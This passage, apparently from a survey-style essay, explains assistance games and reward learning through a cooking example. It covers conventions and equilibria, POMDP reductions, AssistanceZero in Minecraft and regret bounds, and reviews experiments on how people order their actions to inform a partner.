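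The same could happen in the kitchen if a large jar hid the flour from her. She would have to start with chocolate or apples, and for a cake she would nearly always choose the chocolate, whether or not she enjoyed starting with it. Her choosing it would be only about 1.02 times as likely if she enjoyed starting with it as if she did not. A robot that thought she could have started with the flour would use the earlier ratio of 2.7 for each cake, and might soon be copying a habit she does not have.

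Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in small grid worlds with patches of lava. The median loss was zero in every class of error, because the robot's belief often did not shift enough to change its behaviour. The average loss was much higher in one class, where the human lacked the best option and the human's and robot's sets each contained options missing from the other. In a separate example, the simulated human considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, and this one error led it to infer a badly mistaken reward.

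They also found that such errors cancel out on average, so that the expected loss is zero, if the human would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. The jar example does not meet these conditions, because a human cooking alone with the flour in view would usually have taken it.

### A learner that expects teaching

One could object that the problem is the model of the human, which designers can change while still keeping reward learning separate from acting. Reward learning does not require the human to act as if alone. Informative demonstrations can help even a learner that does not expect them, as in the navigation experiment.

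Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a learner that does expect informative demonstrations. They start with the teacher's problem of finding the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner can perform almost as well as the teacher. Some efficient demonstrations are much more useful than others. In a small grid of white and grey cells, a route from one starting point leaves open whether the two colours are equally bad, while a route from another detours around a grey cell, which shows that grey is worse. A learner that knows its teacher chose the examples to be informative can learn more from them than one that treats them as random samples of the teacher's behaviour.

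The teacher here chooses which situations to demonstrate, but in each one she still follows the best policy for the task. A kitchen demonstration could begin with the flour already on the counter. Her best move would then be to get the filling, which would reveal the dessert without any extra work. Starting with the chocolate while the flour is still in the cupboard would not qualify, because it is not the best way to make a cake.

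A learner could go further and use the pedagogic human's policy as its likelihood. It would then have the missing explanation, that she started with the chocolate because a helper was watching. This should stop the robot from copying the detour when it bakes alone. Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how much such an addition can help. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that models her as close to optimal is very confident that she does not care about it. A learner that also allows for people who overvalue the present never becomes confident of this.

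Telling signals from tastes may still take a while. A pedagogic human starts a cake with chocolate 95 per cent of the time, and a human with the enjoyment described above does so 73 per cent of the time. If the two explanations begin equally likely, five chocolate-first cakes in a row favour signalling by less than 4 to 1. The learner also needs to know whether a helper was present and how that helper would have responded to each ingredient, so the estimating process now needs a model of the acting process.

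### What still has to happen in one episode

If the robot has the right model of the human, it can learn the reward and act in separate processes on any task where she finishes teaching before it begins. This holds even when she gives something up to teach, as in the stationery example. The robot can work out its belief about the reward from her policy, then act on the mean of that belief without doing any worse.

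The kitchen is different because the robot must choose the vessel before she has finished. Months of recordings could teach it that chocolate first means cake, but to benefit from knowing this, the robot still has to see that she starts with chocolate today, change its belief about today's dessert, and choose the vessel accordingly.

Moving this last inference into the acting process would work, but it would turn reward learning into assistance. The estimating process would learn how she cooks in general, and the acting process would treat today's dessert as a hidden part of the state, which her moves gradually reveal. Shah explained on TalkRL that researchers can turn an assistance problem into a single-agent problem this way, by treating the reward as something hidden in the environment and the human's behaviour as part of how the environment works. The robot then has to plan over its possible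 beliefs, which takes considerable computation.

The software can still have separate parts. The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to build houses in Minecraft uses a neural network with one output for the goal and another for the human's next action. A search procedure uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. They chose this design because a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together from the same noisy reward, barely helped. The best version of that method built about 7 per cent of the goal structure, compared with 27 per cent for their assistant. Their assistant makes its predictions separately from choosing its actions, but the predictions change with every move, and it uses them while the house is still being built.

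In one case the assistant built a set of walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. This physical action also informed the assistant, but it was not a sacrifice like fetching the chocolate first, because the block had to be removed anyway.

People who built houses with this assistant rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full system of reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because a single step, such as moving left, is hard to judge in isolation. The ratings show that learning during a task can work with real people, but without that comparison they do not measure how much a robot loses by learning the reward separately from acting.

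## How the partners come to share an interpretation

A robot that learns while the human cooks can still respond wrongly if it misinterprets her first move. Starting with flour is easier to misinterpret than starting with chocolate, because both desserts need flour.

### Two equally good conventions

When cake and pie are equally likely, the pair does best with a convention, a shared rule linking first moves to goals. Chocolate first for cake and flour first for pie averages 8.5 if the robot brings the dish as soon as it sees flour, compared with 8 for signalling both desserts and 7.5 for signalling neither.

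The best convention signals only one dessert, which saves the detour on pie days. The robot can infer the other dessert from the missing signal. The mirror-image convention, flour for cake and apples for pie, also averages 8.5. Nothing in the kitchen favours either convention, so the partners could easily settle on different ones. The table gives the average payoff for each combination, assuming the robot always brings the tin after chocolate and the dish after apples.

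| Human's first moves | Robot brings the dish after flour | Robot brings the tin after flour | Robot waits after flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate for cake, flour for pie | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.75 |
| Flour for cake, apples for pie | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.75 |
| Chocolate for cake, apples for pie | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Flour for both | 7 | 7 | 7.5 |

If the human follows one convention and the robot follows the other, their average falls to 6.5, which is worse than the 7.5 they would get with no signals and a robot that waits. They still get 8 on the days when she signals, but on the other days the robot sees flour and brings the wrong vessel, so they get 5.

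Signalling both desserts gives 8 whatever the robot does after flour, so the human should rely on a convention only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that the robot shares it. If the robot knows that she signals only one dessert but not which, it should bring the dish after flour if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that she signals cake, and the tin if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that she signals pie. Otherwise it should wait.

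Unequal odds can break the tie. If pie has probability q, the chocolate convention averages 8 + q and the apple convention averages 9 − q, so it is better to signal the rarer dessert. If q is 0.6, the averages are 8.6 and 8.4. Two partners who know the odds could each work this out without talking. But the four-step reasoning described earlier leads to the chocolate convention only when q is above 0.625.

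People can also break ties by choosing whichever option stands out. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. People tend to match the colours, although the reverse would work just as well if both partners expected it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious solutions focal points. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need some way to account for them, which their method lacks.

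### When neither partner can gain by changing alone

Hadfield-Menell says that two policies are in pedagogic equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. Because the partners share one reward, the best possible pair of policies is always an equilibrium. The reverse is not true. Of the 243 pairs of policies in the kitchen, 11 are equilibria when the desserts are equally likely:

- Six average 8.5. Three follow each convention, and they differ only in how the robot would respond to the one ingredient that the human never takes first.
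- One averages 8. She signals both desserts, and the robot would wait if it saw flour.
- Four average 7.5. She always starts with flour and the robot waits. It would not bring the tin after chocolate or the dish after apples.

The last group shows how partners can get stuck. If the robot would ignore the chocolate, the human only wastes effort by fetching it first. As long as she never fetches it first, the robot loses nothing by being prepared to ignore it. They would both have to change together to do better.

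Hadfield-Menell proves that equilibria can fall short of the best result even when the human could signal without any loss. In his example, a robot watches a human move around a map with no lava, then chooses whether to work on a map with lava or one without. The human either likes lava or dislikes it equally strongly, and the robot considers both equally likely. Her other preferences are the same in either case, and she has several equally good routes on the first map.

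If she picks among these routes at random, the robot learns nothing about whether she likes lava and has to guess. Neither partner can improve on this alone. If they agree that one route means "I like lava" and another means "I dislike it", the robot always chooses the right map and she loses nothing. Swapping the meanings of the two routes would work just as well if both partners did it. If only one did, the robot would choose the wrong map every time.

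The assistive bandit, in which the human learns her preferences as she goes, has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell reports that if the human uses her suggestions purely as a code and the robot decodes them with a different rule, the pair can do arbitrarily badly.

### Turning two decision-makers into one

One way to give the partners a shared interpretation is to compute the best pair of policies before they start. This is hard in the general case, where every team member may have private information, because each must keep track of what the others believe. The time exact methods need can then grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

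An assistance game is simpler because only the human has private information, and all of it is in the reward parameter θ. Researchers can therefore turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. Hadfield-Menell explains the conversion with an imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both partners can see but does not know θ. In the kitchen, the coordinator would work as follows:

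1. It gives the human a rule such as "take chocolate if you want cake and flour if you want pie".
2. It sees which ingredient she takes and updates its belief about the dessert.
3. It tells the robot which vessel to bring.

The coordinator knows exactly what the robot knows, so their beliefs about the dessert are the same. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ. Neither partner needs to remember the whole history or form beliefs about beliefs.

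Both partners can work out the coordinator's instructions in advance, so they do not need a real coordinator. The conversion makes the best policies easier to find, but if two sets of instructions are equally good, the partners must still choose the same one as their convention.

It also leaves a large number of rules to compare. With |A_H| actions and |Θ| goals, the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules to choose from for the human. The kitchen has only 9, but with the same three first moves and 20 desserts, it would have about 3.5 billion.

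### The hidden-goal model

An earlier model avoids comparing rules by treating the person's policy as given. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) defined a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which a person and an assistant take turns acting, and the assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions but not her goal. Her actions depend only on her goal and the current state, possibly with some randomness, so she does not adjust them to what the assistant believes. The partners therefore have no convention to negotiate, and the assistant only has to find the best response to her policy.

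Even this is hard in general. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for PSPACE-complete problems.

The proof turns a known logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle has a list of conditions on some yes-or-no variables, and the person and the assistant take turns setting the variables. The person's hidden goal is one of the conditions, and she sets her variables at random. The assistant earns a reward of 1 if the hidden condition holds at the end. It is certain to earn this only if it can satisfy every condition whatever she does, and deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete.

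Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, because the person's actions give the assistant almost no evidence about her goal until it is too late to help. They also studied an easier case in which the person acts sensibly on her own, accepts help only when it suits her goal, and loses nothing when the assistant offers the wrong help. In this case, a simple assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. On average, the difference is at most the entropy of the goals, which measures the initial uncertainty about which goal the person has. The kitchen does not meet these conditions, because the wrong vessel loses 4.

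### Computing her response instead of trying every rule

The exact method of Malik and colleagues, mentioned earlier, lets the human respond to the robot without comparing all her possible rules. It works backwards from the end of the task, as standard POMDP methods do. It considers plans σ for the robot, each consisting of an action a_R to take now and a further plan v(a_H) for every action a_H that the human might take next. Because she knows θ, the method can calculate what each of her actions would earn under that plan and assume that she picks the best one. The value of the plan is

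α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_{a_H} Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α_{v(a_H)}(s′; θ).

The ordinary Bellman update would treat the human partner's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. In this version, the maximum is her best response to the robot's plan.

In the kitchen, the robot does nothing before the human moves, so a plan specifies its response to each ingredient. The table shows the value of five of the 27 plans if the human responds as well as she can.

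| Robot's plan | She wants cake | She wants pie | Average at equal odds | Average with pie at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin after chocolate, dish otherwise | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Dish after apples, tin otherwise | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Tin after chocolate, dish after apples, wait after flour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Always wait | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always dish | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8.2 |

The first plan is at least as good as each of the last three for both desserts, so the method can discard those three. The first two plans, which are the two conventions, tie when the two desserts are equally likely, and the algorithm would return whichever one its tie-breaking rule chose. A robot using this algorithm could therefore compute an optimal policy and still misread a human who had computed the other one.

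Malik and colleagues proved that their method always finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of |A_H| to the power |Θ|. They tested it on variants of the soup-and-sandwich cooking game described earlier. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved games with up to six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. Both methods took longer with more ingredients. With three, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and theirs took five seconds.

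They also used the same idea in approximate methods for larger games, and solved one with about 10 billion states. These games are still far smaller than most real tasks. The reduction in computation also does not make assistance games easy to solve in general because, as Fisac and colleagues point out, even POMDPs are PSPACE-complete.

### How ingredients come to stand for recipes

The game with soup and sandwiches also has competing conventions. Both meals need meat, which the robot prepares first, and one portion of bread. Soup also needs two portions of tomatoes, and a sandwich needs a second portion of bread.

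If the human acts as if she were alone, she might start a soup with any of the three ingredients and a sandwich with either meat or bread. If she starts with bread, the robot can't be sure which meal she wants. In the solution described earlier, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Hadfield-Menell describes another solution, in which preparing bread signals a sandwich because the human would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

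Preparing bread could just as well signal soup, and doing nothing could signal a sandwich. In the second round, both partners would then prepare tomatoes for soup or bread for a sandwich. All three conventions finish either meal in two rounds. But if she prepares bread to signal soup and the robot thinks she wants a sandwich, it adds a second portion of bread and spoils the soup.

Malik and colleagues also tested how well the solutions work when the human makes errors, using three ingredients and four recipes. They trained robots on different assumptions about how rational the human was. When the simulated human signalled, the pairs prepared the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time on average, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she was noisy. The signalling humans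 came from the same kind of solution as the robots, so these results show that shared signals can survive some noise, but not what would happen if the partners had learned different signals.

### Equilibrium with a noisy human

The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium of Fisac and colleagues builds noise into the partners' reasoning. The method looks for three things that are consistent with each other: a noisily rational human policy, robot beliefs based on that policy, and action values based on how the robot would act on those beliefs. It solves for all three together at every step of the task, working backwards from the end. The four-step chain, by contrast, stops after a set number of reasoning steps.

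In the soup-and-salad kitchen described earlier, either partner can chop vegetables or slice bread, but only the robot can toast bread or purée tomatoes. The human therefore cannot make soup alone, which gives her a strong reason to correct a robot that expects salad.

Noise also removes some of the bad equilibria in the cake-and-pie kitchen. Suppose β is 1, the desserts are equally likely, and the robot waits after every ingredient. The human sometimes starts a cake with chocolate by chance, but almost never starts a pie that way. The robot should therefore bring the tin when it sees chocolate, which gives the human a reason to fetch chocolate first on purpose. This eliminates the equilibria in which the robot ignores the chocolate.

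The two conventions remain, each averaging about 8.3, as does signalling both desserts, which averages 7.8. Noise can therefore help the partners discover that a signal is useful, but it does not help them choose which convention to use. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium may not be unique.

### Training a robot on a model of people

Designers can avoid choosing a convention by having the robot adapt to how people already behave. Laidlaw and colleagues took this approach with AssistanceZero, their algorithm for training an assistant in Minecraft. They fixed a model of the human, then trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. Fixing the human model makes the robot the only decision-maker, as in the hidden-goal model, but the task is too large for exact methods.

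The human and the assistant build a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and only the human sees the plan. Each partner has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. The pair gains one point for every correct change to a block and loses one point for every wrong change.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero is given the rules and goal of its game, whereas AssistanceZero has to search using the predictions described earlier. It samples the human's responses from these predictions and averages the rewards over the goals she might have.

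The assistant also needs to remember earlier moves. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory, the assistant's share of the finished house fell from about 25 per cent to roughly zero.

To choose a model of human behaviour, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped. The researchers then compared eight models. Two learned to build efficiently from rewards, three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with a search for good actions, a method called piKL. The table shows four of the models. A lower prediction error means that the model assigned higher probabilities to what people did.

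| Human model | Prediction error, building alone | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on rewards | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, trained on rewards | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained on rewards built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Pure imitation predicted actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The combined model came close to people on both measures.

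Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained on piKL models generally did best, and those trained on the reward-based models did worst. One of the reward-based models approximates a noisily rational human, which the kitchen calculations also assume, so this result is a reason to be cautious about that assumption. It is useful in a task with three first moves, but it can poorly describe how people carry out a long task.

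With the combined model as its partner, the final assistant reduced the number of blocks the simulated human had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241. In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house several times and needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

This approach lets the assistant learn any conventions that appear in the recordings, without the designers having to identify them. The partners cannot develop a better convention together, because the human model does not change while the assistant trains. If people rarely signal in the recordings, the assistant has little chance to learn what their signals mean.

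### Learning a convention through repetition

If the same two partners work together many times, they can learn to coordinate from the results. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies partners who repeat a single exchange for T rounds. Each round has a reward between 0 and 1, and the human's preference can change from round to round. The assistant learns the reward for its own response, but not what the reward would have been for a different one.

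The measure of success is assistance regret, which compares what the partners earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds:

R_T^α = α max_{π_H, π_A} Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ r(π_H,ₜ, π_A,ₜ; θₜ).

With α = 1, the partners must match the best pair's reward to have no regret. With a smaller α, they need to match only that fraction of it. In the kitchen, over 100 days with 50 cakes and 50 pies, either convention would have earned 850. Partners who used the no-signal policy for the first 20 days and then a convention would earn 830 if the desserts stayed evenly mixed, so their regret with α = 1 would be 20.

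In the learning method, the human plans a good pair of policies, follows her half, and changes the plan as rarely as possible. The assistant keeps a separate record for each action she might take and learns which response works best after it. In the kitchen, she might keep starting cakes with chocolate and pies with flour. The robot would find that helping to make a pie usually works after she starts with flour, and would learn the convention without being told. If she kept switching conventions, it would have to keep relearning.

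The partners' regret is at most the regret of her planning method, plus the loss the assistant incurs in keeping up with her changes, plus a small term to cover an unusually large number of changes. With α set to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the total grows no faster than T to the power 3/4, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero or below.

The partners can learn faster if they agree on a code in advance. The human can then use a sequence of actions to tell the assistant its new policy, so the assistant does not have to discover it by trial and error. Apart from logarithmic factors, this reduces the growth of regret over T rounds from T to the power 3/4 to the square root of T, which is the best possible rate. For 10,000 rounds, these expressions equal 1,000 and 100, but they leave out factors that depend on the number of actions, so they do not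 predict the regret in a particular game.

The fraction 1 − 1/e is a serious limitation. In the kitchen at equal odds, it guarantees a long-run average of only 5.4, less than the 7.5 the partners would get with no signals. They could do much better than the guarantee, and in such a small game they could calculate the best pair. The guarantee is more useful in games with too many policies to compare.

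No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction in all such games with regret that grows more slowly than T, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. The proof uses games in which the human's action serves only as a signal. If she has k signals, the assistant can use at most k different responses, and each response suits some of her possible goals. Choosing the k responses that together suit the most goals is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is known to be NP-hard.

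The guarantees also require that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what the partners do. Suppose the human has three possible goals but only two signals, and an opponent chooses her goal each round after studying the partners' past behaviour. Because the partners make any random choices separately, the opponent can always find a goal that they will communicate successfully at most half the time. A fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds, so the partners' regret, measured with α = 1, is at least one sixth of the number of rounds, however long they practise.

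## Whether people order their moves to inform a partner

The theory assumes that people choose some of their moves for what a partner will infer from them. Experiments can test this. They resemble the cake example most closely if the researchers don't ask people to inform their partner and if people must give something up to do so. The cook who fetches the chocolate first acts unprompted and gives up 1.

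### Helping with a secret goal

In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) paired people online for a game about moving coloured blocks between rooms. The board had three rooms, each containing two smaller ones, and ten red, blue and green blocks, some covering others. One player, the principal, received a secret goal such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. On each turn the principal moved one block, and then the other player, the helper, could move a block or pass. Eighty pairs provided usable data, each playing ten games without changing roles.

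The goals came from a list of 48, which included moving blocks of one colour, covering or uncovering blocks, and clearing or filling a room. The researchers encouraged the players to cooperate and share the work as much as possible, but did not ask the principals to teach or demonstrate anything.

To score a move, Kumar and Steyvers calculated the fewest moves needed to complete the goal before and after it. A useful move lowered this number. For each useful move, they counted how many of the 48 goals it was consistent with. In one example, the goal is to move all the blue blocks to room C. Moving an uncovered blue block there is consistent with six goals, while moving a green block off a blue one is consistent with twelve. Both moves bring the goal one step closer, but the first leaves the helper with half as many possible goals.

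The researchers ranked the principals' useful first moves by how many goals they left possible and compared the average rank with that of 1,000 useful moves drawn at random. The principals' moves left fewer goals possible than the random ones (χ² = 9.98, p = 0.002).

The analysis compares equally useful moves, so it supports the claim that people order their moves to inform a partner, but not that they would choose a less useful move to do so. The principals were like a cook whose chocolate is next to the flour and who can start with either without extra effort. The comparison also assumes that a player with no helper would choose evenly among the useful moves. Such a player might prefer to put a blue block straight into room C before uncovering any others, because that step is more obvious. Kumar and Steyvers did not test solitary players, so they could not rule this out.

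The helpers were cautious. More than 40 per cent of their first moves were passes, compared with about a quarter of their moves overall, and they made more useful moves as the game went on. Passing early resembles the kitchen robot waiting for a second ingredient, and it is sensible if even an informative first move leaves six goals possible. Kumar and Steyvers also suggest that the helpers may not have known which goals were on the list.

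They then compared two models of each player:

- The baseline principal is noisily rational and considers only whether a move is useful. The pragmatic principal favours moves that raise the helper's belief in the true goal.
- The baseline helper infers the goal and treats passing as a move that achieves nothing. The careful helper is more likely to pass when the two most probable goals are close together.

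In the example with the blue blocks, the baseline principal makes each of the two moves with probability 0.023. The pragmatic principal makes the more informative move with probability 0.007 and the other with probability 0.005, a ratio of 1.4. Kumar and Steyvers fitted the models to each person's first moves and found that the pragmatic principal ranked the moves people had made higher than the baseline did. Only the careful helper reproduced the large share of passes.

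The researchers added the careful helper's passing rule to account for this behaviour, so the model's fit shows only that uncertainty about the goal could explain the passes. The models also cover only first moves, so they do not show whether principals kept choosing informative moves after the helper joined in.

### What people do when asked to show

Explicit instructions make informative behaviour easier to identify, because researchers can compare people who are showing a task with people who are just doing it. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), made this comparison in two experiments. Their model of a demonstrator starts with an observer who interprets a path as that of somebody doing the task alone. The demonstrator then picks a path j to show the reward function R with probability

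P_show(j | R) = P_obs(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_obs(R | j′)^α,

where P_obs is the observer's belief and α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative paths.

Ho and colleagues prove that, when two routes are equally good, this demonstrator will prefer the one that is harder to confuse with a route to a different goal. Suppose somebody who wants goal X takes each of two routes to it 40 per cent of the time. Somebody who wants goal Y mistakenly takes the first route to X 15 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent of the time. If both goals are equally likely, the observer's belief in X is 0.73 after the first route and 0.89 after the second. With α = 10, the demonstrator takes the second route 88 per cent of the time.

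In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner would do after seeing their path. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from the side that best distinguished the goal from the others. People showing a partner their path did so in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. The people showing their path chose routes that identified the goal earlier, even though arriving there would have identified it anyway.

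In the second experiment, the demonstrators had more to convey. Another 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points. Participants knew which colours were safe in each round. Those in the showing group also knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

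People just doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of coloured tiles after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
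| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The longer paths took time, but the points that the two groups earned on the grid did not differ (p = 0.80), because steps carried no penalty and the showing group kept to safe tiles.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard reward learner, which finds the reward weights that make the observed behaviour most likely and does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching. It came closer to the true rewards when it learned from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. These people knew nothing about the learner's method, whereas the instructive demonstrator in the navigation experiment described earlier was an algorithm that used a model of how the robot would learn.

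### Giving up points to inform a partner

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a demonstrator who cares about both the task and the observer's belief. Its first experiment builds on the earlier work with coloured tiles and has the same design and number of participants, so it should not count as an independent replication. It adds a comparison of models fitted to each person. A planning model without the observer adequately fit people who were just doing the task (p = 0.15), but was clearly inadequate for those who were demonstrating it.

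In the second experiment, people had to give up points to make informative moves. Eighty people moved towards a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile they landed on. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter. Everyone knew which kind they had. The 41 people in the showing group also knew that a partner would watch and guess the kind, and that they would win 50 points if the partner guessed right and lose 50 if not.

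The showing group made about 0.7 more jumps per round. The odds that a jump was risky, meaning it might land on red, were also about 2.7 times as high. Jumping over a red tile with a strong jumper loses 2.5 points on average, since it fails one time in four. A right guess leaves the demonstrator 100 points better off than a wrong one, so the risk is worth taking if it makes a right guess at least 2.5 percentage points more likely, ignoring any difference in steps.

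The risky jumps also suggest that participants expected an observer to think about their intentions. Such an observer learns more from a risky jump than from a safe one, because few people would try to cross a red tile on a weak jumper, while an observer who only counts how often a jumper works learns the same amount from both. In simulations, a demonstrator who expected an observer to only count jumped more often than somebody just doing the task, but took no extra risks. Only a demonstrator who expected the observer to think about intentions took more risky jumps, as the participants did.

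In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), a sender and a receiver each had a goal square on a grid, but only the sender knew where the receiver's goal was. She moved a token from the start to her own goal, and the receiver then tried to work out his own goal from her path. If he succeeded, each player earned 10 points minus the number of steps she had taken.

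The researchers studied two samples, the first with 29 pairs and the second with 31. Each pair played 120 rounds. The researchers identified three main types of message.

| What the sender did | Share of messages | Receiver found the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Left the direct route to enter his goal, then went on to hers | 64%, 55% | 87%, 88% |
| Stepped back and forth between his goal and the next square | 21%, 27% | 63%, 76% |
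| Passed through his goal without marking it | 15%, 18% | 42%, 29% |

The last two types were more common when the receiver's goal lay on the sender's direct route. In those cases, stepping back and forth added at least two steps. If the direct route takes three steps, failed rounds earn nothing, and the success rates in the table apply, passing through would earn each player an average of 2.9 points in the first sample and 2.0 in the second. A single step back and forth would earn 3.2 and 3.8. This comparison is rough because different pairs may have used different messages, but it suggests that senders gained more points from the signal than they lost by taking extra steps.

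Buidze and colleagues explain the messages in terms of surprise. People expect a moving token to keep going straight, so turning is surprising and reversing even more so. In their model, the sender makes surprising moves to mark the receiver's goal, then takes the shortest path to her own. The model produced messages much like those people had designed. Receivers' pupils also widened more at steps that the model rated as more surprising.

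Senders in this game did give something up to inform a partner, but informing him was part of their assigned task, and they could earn nothing unless he understood. The researchers also prevented them from marking the square by pausing on it, which might have let them signal without giving anything up. The cook has an easier way to finish her cake and must decide for herself whether to signal.

Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) came closer to studying that decision in *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*. They gave pairs of people a joint movement task in which signalling was costly. Their model predicts that some pairs will settle on signalling and others on not signalling, and they observed both. People signalled less when it cost more and when the receiver was less uncertain.

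The kitchen calculations predict the same pattern. A detour that takes more effort can remove the reason to signal, and the average gain from signalling only cake falls from 1 when the desserts are equally likely to 0.15 when pie has probability 0.95. Because of this agreement, Leibfried and colleagues' experiment is some of the best evidence that people weigh the effort of a signal against its usefulness, although they tested movements and not the order of steps in a recipe.

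People also inform each other through small changes in how they move. *Joint Action*, a review of research on coordination, describes experiments in which only one partner knew the target of a movement. That partner lifted their hand higher than usual, which helped the other recognise the target. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that in such cases, as with the chocolate, the same movement both performs the task and informs the partner. Exaggerating a movement takes effort, and Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2015) say in *Interactional leader* that it is an open question how people balance this effort against the benefit over repeated interactions.

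### How observers interpret informative actions

Ho and colleagues also tested whether people learn more from a demonstration when they expect it to be informative. They showed new participants the recorded paths over coloured tiles and asked which colours were safe. They told some of these observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, but did not tell the others.

Watching someone demonstrate the task rather than just do it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Knowing that the demonstrator meant to communicate multiplied them by only 1.14. Both increased observers' confidence by similar amounts.

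In a second test, 320 people watched the recordings with the jumper tiles and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the demonstrator had been showing, but knowing about that intention made no difference (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that, with only two possibilities, interpretation could add little to the demonstrations. The same happens in the kitchen when the chocolate alone is enough for a literal robot to bring the tin.

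Interpretation matters more when an action looks odd and its result could be explained in several ways. *Communication in Action* discusses an experiment by Király and colleagues in which infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head, with her hands either free or holding a blanket around herself. The infants copied the head movement more often when her hands had been free, but the researchers found this difference only when she had first caught the infants' attention and called them by name.

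Ho and colleagues explain this in the same way as the two robots' interpretations of the chocolate. An observer who expects no teaching can dismiss the adult's odd action as a lapse, but one who expects teaching concludes that using the head must matter because her hands were free. When she is using her hands to hold the blanket, that explains why she used her head. Their model reproduces this pattern, but they fitted it to results that were already known.

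Another experiment they discuss, by Butler and Markman, varied only the adult's apparent intention. An adult put a magnetic block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. She either seemed to drop it by accident, placed it there without comment, or told the child to watch before placing it. The children then received blocks that looked the same but were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had been told to watch explored these blocks for longer and tried more often to pick up paper clips with them. The accidental and silent placements had similar effects, and three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

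Adults, too, reason about what else someone could have done. Across six experiments, *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* found that people draw very similar conclusions from words and from non-linguistic actions such as pointing. These inferences depended on what the speaker knew and disappeared when the movements before a word were not part of an intentional message.

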